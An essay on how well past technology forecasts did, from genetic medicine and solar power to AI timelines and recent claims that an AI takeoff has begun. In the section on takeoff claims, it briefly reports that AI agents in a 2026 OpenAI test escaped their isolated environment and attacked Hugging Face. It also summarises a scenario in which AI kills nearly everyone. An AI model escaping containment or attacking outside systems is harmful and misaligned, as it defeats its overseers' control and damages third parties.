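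The forecast of a dozen tests literally came true. By 2010 several companies offered to estimate a customer's risk of more than a dozen diseases from a saliva sample. But the estimates were of little use to most people. Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease in a study that followed more than 19,000 women for about 12 years. The variants did not improve predictions based on ordinary risk factors, and asking about family history worked better. Collins acknowledged in 2010 that the genome's effect on medical care had so far been modest.

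Many geneticists had assumed that a fairly small number of common variants would explain much of the risk of each common disease. This was reasonable because single genes cause many rare diseases. Anyone with the faulty gene for Huntington's disease, for example, will almost certainly develop it if they live long enough. If a handful of genes had mattered nearly as much in diabetes, a test could have identified the people at risk, and each gene would have been an obvious drug target.

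From about 2005, researchers could compare the DNA of thousands of patients and healthy people, and they found very many variants with tiny effects. A typical one might raise a person's risk of a disease from 10% to 11 or 12%. Teri Manolio and colleagues reported in 2009 that the 18 variants then known for type 2 diabetes accounted for only about 6% of its heritability, the part of the variation in risk that comes from genes. The assumption did hold for macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, where five variants explained about half the heritability.

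A variant with a small effect can still lead researchers to a good drug, because a drug can change a protein's activity much more than the natural variant does. In 2003 researchers linked a gene called PCSK9 to very high cholesterol, and drugs that block its protein reached the market in 2015. This was close to what Collins had promised, but such cases remained unusual. The most successful new diabetes drugs of the following years came from research on gut hormones that had begun long before the genome project.

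Genetic medicine has done better against rare diseases, and against cancers where doctors can match a drug to the tumour's mutations. Collins helped find the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, and a drug combination that could help about 90% of patients won American approval in 2019. In 2017 American regulators approved their first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. In late 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own cells. Its American list price was $2.2 million, and patients need chemotherapy before they receive it.

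Forecasts for nuclear power were wrong mainly about cost, and those for machine translation were wrong about both date and method. Forecasts for genetic medicine were wrong about all three. Treatments for rare diseases arrived late and remain very expensive, while for most common diseases the proposed mechanism was wrong. Yet the underlying technology improved quickly. Reading one person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Cheap sequencing allowed researchers to discover how complicated common diseases were.

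### Mobile phones

Around 1980, the telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many people would use mobile phones in 2000. McKinsey forecast about 900,000, according to later press accounts. The United States alone passed that number in 1987 and had 109 million subscribers at the end of 2000, about 120 times the forecast. Some accounts say the forecast was for the whole world, which would make the error several times larger.

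The forecast made sense for the phones of the time. Motorola's first handheld model, which went on sale a few years later for almost $4,000, weighed nearly two pounds and had enough battery for about half an hour of conversation. Few people would ever have bought that phone. The forecast failed because phones became small and cheap, networks spread, and each new subscriber gave others another reason to carry one.

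The mistake was costly. When AT&T broke up in 1984, the local telephone companies it spun off kept the mobile business. Ten years later, AT&T paid more than $11 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back into it.

AT&T had previously made the opposite mistake with its Picturephone, which let callers see each other. Around 1970 it expected a million to be in use by 1980, but it never had as many as a thousand in service. That failure gave the company some reason to be cautious about the next new kind of telephone.

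### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has underestimated solar power repeatedly. Solar capacity worldwide was about 23 gigawatts (GW) in 2009.

| IEA publication | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in about January 2015 |
| 2020 | About 130 GW added a year in 2023–25 | Roughly 350 to 450 GW added in 2023 |

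By the end of 2024 the world had about 1,900 GW of solar capacity, nearly eight times what the IEA had projected for 2030. The 2023 figure is a range because there are different ways of measuring a solar panel's capacity.

The IEA defends its long-range figures as scenarios, not forecasts. They show what would happen if governments kept to existing or announced policies. Governments kept adding new ones, which explains part of the gap. But the agency also expected yearly installations to level off, edition after edition, while they kept growing, so it had grounds to correct for the error.

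Falling costs explain much of the rest. As a rule of thumb, the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total installed doubles. Growth from 23 to 244 GW is 3.4 doublings, which would cut the price to 0.8^3.4, or about 47% of where it started. Growth from 23 to 1,900 GW is 6.4 doublings, which would cut it to about 24%. Lower prices lead to more installations, which lower prices again. A forecaster who assumes too little growth will therefore also predict too small a fall in price, which makes the low growth look reasonable.

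Solar power had earlier fallen short of expectations. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting hydroelectric power and wood as solar. The country missed it by a wide margin. A writer could cite solar power as an example of either hype or excessive caution, depending on which decade's expectations they chose.

### Why a list of failures is not enough

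A list of 20 failed predictions of transformation shows that such predictions can fail, but not how often. Calculating the failure rate also requires knowing how many predictions people made and how many came true. If all the others came true, the same 20 failures would be 80% of 25 predictions but only 2% of 1,000.

The usual lists of failed forecasts are weighted towards those that were too optimistic. Company heads announce bold dates to reporters, who can mock them later, whereas a cautious forecast often stays in a consultant's report and makes a duller story. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program a computer to do. Only six years later, Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, but Levy and Murnane's example is much less famous than Musk's forecast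 of a million robotaxis.

Adding mobile phones and solar power does not make the sample representative, because people remember those forecasts, too, for being badly wrong. A fair count has to include predictions chosen before anyone knows the result, with rules for judging them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done this on a small scale since 2018 by publishing dated predictions about driverless cars and other technologies. He reviews them every year and marks which were too optimistic and which were too pessimistic.

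## Adoption lags and forecast accuracy across many technologies

Brooks wrote down his predictions before he knew the results, but he is only one forecaster. Researchers have also gathered larger samples, some of how long technologies took to spread and others of how often forecasts came true.

### Hybrid corn

In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary corn with hybrid corn, grown from seed that breeders made by crossing selected inbred plants. It gave bigger harvests, but farmers had to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied its spread through 31 states and 132 smaller districts, using yearly figures for the share of corn land planted with hybrids.

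He fitted a logistic curve to each area. If P is the share planted with hybrids, K the ceiling and t the year, the curve becomes a straight line when written as

log(P ÷ (K − P)) = a + b × t.

Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, trying different values until the points lay roughly on a line. He then fitted the line to the observations between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. The slope b measures the speed of adoption, and an area takes 4.4 ÷ b years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

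| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Slope (b) | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Southern farmers had no suitable hybrid seed to buy until the mid-1940s, which made them look slow to adopt it. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region separately, and seed companies began where they expected the most profit. Griliches found that once good seed was on sale, farmers switched faster and more completely where they gained more from it. An adoption lag can therefore include both the time before a usable product is available and the time people take to accept it.

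The curves fit very well, perhaps partly because government statisticians were told to use a growth curve when in doubt about the figures. Griliches read their correspondence and thought this had made little difference. He also had the advantage of hindsight, since most areas were near their ceilings by the time he estimated those ceilings.

One forecaster, the Iowa farm journalist Henry A. Wallace, got the timing right. In March 1925 he wrote that no hybrid seed was yet for sale but that the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years". Adoption in Iowa passed 10% in 1936 and reached 90% in 1940.

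Wallace also helped to bring it about. He founded the leading hybrid seed company in 1926 and became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. Sutch argued in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008) that early adoption owed more to publicity from Wallace's department than to profit. In field trials from 1926 to 1940, hybrids yielded at least 1% more than ordinary corn in 164 of 166 comparisons, but in Sutch's view the larger harvest did not clearly repay the cost of the seed before 1937. The droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived unusually well, then persuaded many other farmers. Sutch's account weakens Griliches's explanation of the first few years more than his explanation of the later spread, when hybrids had improved.

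### Horses and tractors

Tractors took far longer to spread. Fewer than 4% of American farms had one in 1920, and only about 23% did in 1940. Farmers kept about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960.

A fitted S-curve can describe this delay but cannot explain it, because it treats adoption as a function of time, as Griliches later noted of his own work. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri offered an explanation using a model of American farming in which nobody lacked information or credit and every farmer chose the cheaper method. The model reproduced the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960 when they included the actual changes in wages, prices and tractor quality.

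Wages affected whether a tractor was worth buying, because farming with horses took more human labour. In an invented example, a tractor costs a farm $600 a year and needs 1,000 hours of work, while a team of horses costs $300 and needs 2,000 hours. At 20 cents an hour, the total is $700 for the horses and $800 for the tractor. At 40 cents, it is $1,100 for the horses and $1,000 for the tractor. Farm wages fell in the Depression and rose steeply in the 1940s. Tractors also improved. Early models could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. Later models could do both, and rubber tyres arrived in the 1930s.

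A good fit shows that slow adoption can be a sensible response to costs, as it was for mill owners who kept their steam engines, but it does not prove that shortages of credit or knowledge were unimportant. To predict when tractors would replace horses, a forecaster in 1920 would have had to predict farm wages 25 years ahead.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

The largest comparison of technologies is Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The technologies include steamships, railways, cars, aircraft, telephones, electricity, medical scanners, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

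For most countries nobody recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. In simplified form, their equation is

log of amount in use = country's level + trend + effect of income + c × log(years since arrival).

The last term adds c ÷ (years since arrival) to the yearly growth rate. If c is 1, the term adds 2 percentage points in 1950 and 1.7 in 1960 for a technology that arrived in 1900. For one that arrived in 1940, it adds 10 points in 1950 and 5 in 1960. If growth is slowing sharply in a country, the technology must have arrived there recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated c and the trend from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed both were the same everywhere.

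Counting from an American patent of 1788, steam and motor ships took an estimated 25 years to reach the United States (1813), 80 to reach Argentina (1868), 113 to reach Japan (1901) and 171 to reach Nigeria (1959).

In the 2008 version of the paper, which gives the fullest details, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept 836 estimates. They discarded most of the others because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag in that version was 47 years, but the median was 35, because some very long lags pull the average up. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%.

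Newer technologies arrived sooner. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter, and the pattern was about the same before and after 1950. An update by three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 41 years. These are some of its results:

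| Technology | Date of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the method. The 2008 study used only countries with more than ten years of data, and the data ended in 2003. A country therefore had to have the internet by about 1993 to be included, so no measured lag for the internet could be much longer than ten years. This problem hardly affects the older technologies, and the fall in the lag from 119 years for ships to 39 for cars is too large to dismiss.

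The shortest lags are also based on a milestone that is easier to reach. For 4G, Fink and colleagues counted the people living within reach of a network, whether or not they used it. Solar power and electric cars don't fit the pattern at all. Their lags also depend on which starting date is chosen, since electric cars were on American roads around 1900.

### What the 45 years leave out

The average measures when a technology reached a country and gives every usable pair equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how long the leading economies take. It also leaves out how widely people then used the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in when technologies arrived but falling further behind in how much they used them. In the 2026 update, developing economies used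 technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies did.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that how much people use a technology does not follow the usual S-curve either. For example, households that already have a telephone can keep making more calls.

Within a single country, newer technologies have not always spread faster than older ones. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared American households' purchases of personal computers after 1971 with their connection to electricity after 1894, and found that the two spread at about the same rate, even though the price of computing was falling at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had. Computer adoption also varied widely by industry. By 1975 computers and software made up more than 5% of the capital in six of 62 American industries, while some others made no real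 use of them until after 1985.

All of these technologies eventually succeeded, as did the household goods that Golder and Tellis studied, so the samples cannot be used to estimate how likely a new technology is to succeed.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list independently. They used a five-point scale: 1 and 2 for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong and 5 for absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

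The judges rated about 45% of the forecasts as correct. About 80% of those about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The judges gave high ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, and some of the lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communications equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and each improvement made further uses affordable. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) thought that the Hudson Institute had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines into a period when it slowed. He thought such a projection would have been too cautious in only one large area, electronics.

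Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) roughly estimated their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the 100 "very likely" innovations more than an 83% chance. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Their wording is somewhat unclear, but on any natural reading they expected many more than 45 successes.

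Long-range forecasts from before the computer age had a similar record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were no more accurate about their own technology than other forecasters, and general technical expertise helped only slightly. Forecasters who expected continuity were not significantly more accurate than those who expected change.

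### How the scoring affects the score

A figure such as 45% depends on the scoring rules. Under Albright's rules, a forecast failed if seven judges scored it 2 and the eighth said "not yet", because the average was 2.125. It would have passed if one of the seven had called it "remarkable" instead.

Vague wording makes forecasts harder to judge. Albright's judges disagreed most about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any exercise fashion could satisfy, and agreed most about clear ones like satellite broadcasts direct to homes. An easy list can also produce a high score without any skill, and we can't easily tell how difficult these forecasts were because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

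The way partial successes are counted can greatly change a forecasting score. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the annual review's forecasts for the following 12 months. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, it marked two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. The success rate is 20% if partial successes count for nothing, 45% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. The choice matters less for 2018 to 2024, because only eight of 59 forecasts were partly right. The success rate for those years is 53% with no credit for partial successes and 59% with half credit.

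The report's own staff grade its forecasts, so the grades may be generous, but they publish the verdicts and readers can regrade the forecasts themselves. Scorers must also decide which version of a forecast counts if the forecasters revise it before it falls due, as happened with *AI 2027*.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about AI made since 1950 for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Of these predictions, 95 included a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when the forecaster made it. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

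Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that the data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used described how a person had reached the prediction, for example by citing an expert's authority. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, researchers working on general AI tended to expect it sooner than other people.

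The finding about 15 to 25 years did not depend on that column. It resembles Finney's remark that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, and gives some reason to distrust a forecast in that range. But it describes only what people predicted and doesn't measure their accuracy. A 25-year forecast made in 2010, for example, is not due until 2035.

Later surveys show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about full automation of every occupation becoming possible, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

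### Forecasts of AI since 2021

Recent forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2022 would be about 13%, but it was 50%.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier contests) answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

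The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
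| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the table is strong evidence of one large error about the pace of AI rather than four separate errors. Multiplying the probabilities for the four results gives about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts, but those would be the odds of all four happening only if the results were independent.

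The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all the questions, the two groups did about equally well.

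Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped considerably, but the combined forecast still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules.

In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked biosecurity experts when an AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but the institute reported that a model did it in early 2025.

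### Capabilities and economic effects

These errors concern what AI systems can do in a test, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts of jobs, output or productivity, which also depend on cost, regulation and how people reorganise their work. In his much older sample, Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves.

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI soon matched radiologists at some tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists do more than read scans, and demand for scans kept growing.

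It is too early to tell whether forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too cautious about the economy, because the questions on how many people work in rich countries and on the share of American output that comes from software and information services fall due in 2030. Another question due that year is whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The first results also don't show whose long-term views to trust, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

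In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month. The panel's first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes forecasts of how widely AI will be used as well as what it will be able to do. The median expert expected that in 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. The median expert also expected that by 2040 AI would have mattered about as much as electricity or the car.

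## Claims since 2023 that an AI takeoff is near or under way

Some people who build AI expect it to matter far more than electricity did, and well before 2040. Since 2025, several of them have said that the takeoff, or the singularity, has already begun.

### Who said what

The best-known claims come from a few industry insiders. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a book-length series of essays by a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, publish essays on their own websites, including Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival AI company.

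In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported what Altman and Musk said in the following days.

| When | Who | Claim | Subject | Date or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | Capability, then research speed | 2027 |
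| October 2024 | Amodei | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 or take much longer | Capability | A detailed definition, but only an earliest date |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI takes over programming in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year | Capability and research speed | Dates and figures for each stage |
| June 2025 | Altman | "the takeoff has started" | Research speed | None for the takeoff itself |
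| January 2026 | Amodei | "This loop has already started" | Research speed | AI may build its successor unaided in one to two years |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Unclear | None |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear | None |

The boldest claims are the hardest to check. Brian Jackson, an analyst Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said the Hugging Face attack did not show that the singularity had arrived, because the agents were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. That test is reasonable, but Altman had never accepted it. He describes a singularity that "happens bit by bit" while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so almost any new ability could count as another sign of it.

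### Dates for human-level AI

Aschenbrenner got his date by extending trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed another threefold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. He wrote that AI had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected a second jump of that size by 2027.

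Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on both growth rates, which rest on data, and a comparison of AI models to students of different ages, which is an analogy. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the argument relied on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's shorter-term prediction, that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, has come true for much desk work. His date for AGI has not yet passed.

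Amodei avoids the term AGI and instead defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It must also work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By December 2026 AI had met part of this definition. It was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and finishing some tasks that would take a skilled person days, but being better than the best people at everything they do on a computer is a much higher standard.

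Amodei has been less precise about when such AI will arrive than about what it is. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if AI kept improving with added computing power for "a year or two longer". The earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027 in about 20 months. A later arrival would be consistent with either date, so neither can be proved wrong in the way Edison's deadline was. Amodei also wrote that there was "a very strong chance" of powerful AI in the next few years, which can be checked by about 2030.

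Anthropic was more definite than its chief executive, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction precise enough to test and put the chance of its coming true at about 6%. Its author still thought that AI of this kind was more likely than not within ten years. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had added intermediate ones that people could check sooner.

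Musk has also pushed back his predicted dates. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he expected this by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

### The loop that "has already started"

Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, citing as evidence that researchers were using AI to do AI research. He admitted that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Amodei made a stronger claim in January 2026, saying that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and was already substantially speeding up work on the next models.

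Such a loop can exist without causing a takeoff, as it did for decades in chip design. Altman and Amodei can see inside their companies, so their statements that AI helps their researchers are some evidence that it does. Those statements are weaker evidence about r, the number that shows whether progress would accelerate, because a company can speed up for other reasons, such as buying more chips.

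Altman gave dates for some smaller predictions. He wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that year's new mathematical proofs have borne this out. He thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He was less definite about the 2030s, writing that they "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, and in the next paragraph that they would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before".

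Altman's essay ends with the promise that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", which resembles Lewis Strauss's 1954 prediction about electricity. Altman also expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity, which power companies still meter seventy years after Strauss's speech.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a scenario that is much easier to check against events. In it, AI can do the work of the best programmers by March 2027, then automates the rest of AI research within months, and far exceeds people at everything by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI companies race ahead and their AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the companies slow down and keep control.

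Early in 2026 the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they had forecast, such as test scores and company revenue, had moved at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptions of how people would use AI were on schedule. The scenario allowed 23 months from publication to automated programming. At 65% of that pace it would take about 35 months, moving the milestone from March 2027 to March 2028. This assumes that the shortfall stays the same, although progress speeds up in the scenario.

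Forecasts from Kokotajlo's group have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that he had expected a date later than 2027 even when he published it. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029, but within three months he moved it about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's reasons included a revised version of METR's time-horizon data and results for several new models.

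A swing of that size shows how much these dates depend on a few recent data points, although forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. If AI takes over programming in mid-2028, the scenario will have been more than a year early, and the revised forecast, which has the same lead author, will have been exactly right.

The revised milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. No company is likely to face that choice, so an observer would have to infer a company's preference from other evidence, such as how much work gets done when the AI is unavailable.

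### What the speakers expect of the economy

None of the statements in the table is mainly about the economy, although most of their authors expect enormous economic effects. Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power before 2030, and that American electricity production would grow by tens of percent. Both predictions are about spending to build AI, which could happen whether or not the AI repaid it, as it did with nuclear reactors.

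Amodei has made the clearest prediction about jobs. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June 2026 he wrote only that there was "a decent possibility" of large, lasting job losses. He also described an adoption lag for drugs. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he feared that AI would produce more candidates than the system could handle.

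Judging by Anthropic's spending, Amodei is much less confident about how soon customers will pay for AI than about what it will be able to do. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was heading for about $10 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion. A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a company that expected that much revenue would have to order the computing power now. Amodei has limited his purchases because the cost could bankrupt Anthropic if the revenue came even a little later than planned. He pointed out that distributing the first Covid-19 vaccines widely took about a year and a half.

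### The words enter politics

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order applies to all AI and does not change its legal definition. Nick Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability, but in American government documents the term now covers even spam filters. Its use there does not show that officials think a takeoff has happened.

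OpenAI has used "takeoff" in its older sense to ask for restraint. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time.

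They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It is also difficult to use for comparing AI with people, because researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted the next word better than people did, when those models could do little else as well as people could.

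In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both main parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. The poll does not show that they expect a takeoff, since someone who worries about job losses or fake videos could give the same answer.

### How scholars read the claims

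Fisher and Severini examined writings from both sides and concluded that the dispute is less about the technology than about history. They call people who expect AI to remake society soon "transformationalists" and divide them into strong transformationalists, who think this is inevitable, and weak ones, who think it is likely. Altman's claim that the takeoff has started fits the strong view. Amodei's essays are closer to the weak view, since he repeatedly warns in them that progress may stall. Weak skeptics, such as Theodore Modis, also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, would not estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

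Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, if only by assumption: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether new ideas will keep overcoming obstacles faster than obstacles appear. They think none of these questions has a scientific answer, and they put the heavier burden of argument on the transformationalists.

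They also found faults on both sides. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, but in the more recent one only 31% of those asked replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. People who expect human-level AI are more likely to attend these conferences and answer these surveys. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

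Since Fisher and Severini finished their paper in January 2025, part of the dispute has turned out to be testable after all. They cite Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human examples will not do better than the people it learned from. The proofs of 2026 are a clear counterexample in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The proofs are much weaker evidence about management or design, where it is hard even to define a right answer.

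Belsunces Gonçalves examined public statements by AI company heads and investors and found them vague about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it would come, how it would make money, and how it would affect government, the economy and human survival. The paper argues that this vagueness is useful to AGI's promoters because they can change what they mean by the term, whereas people soon notice when a new kind of insulin fails. One example is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as a system earning at least $100 billion in profits.

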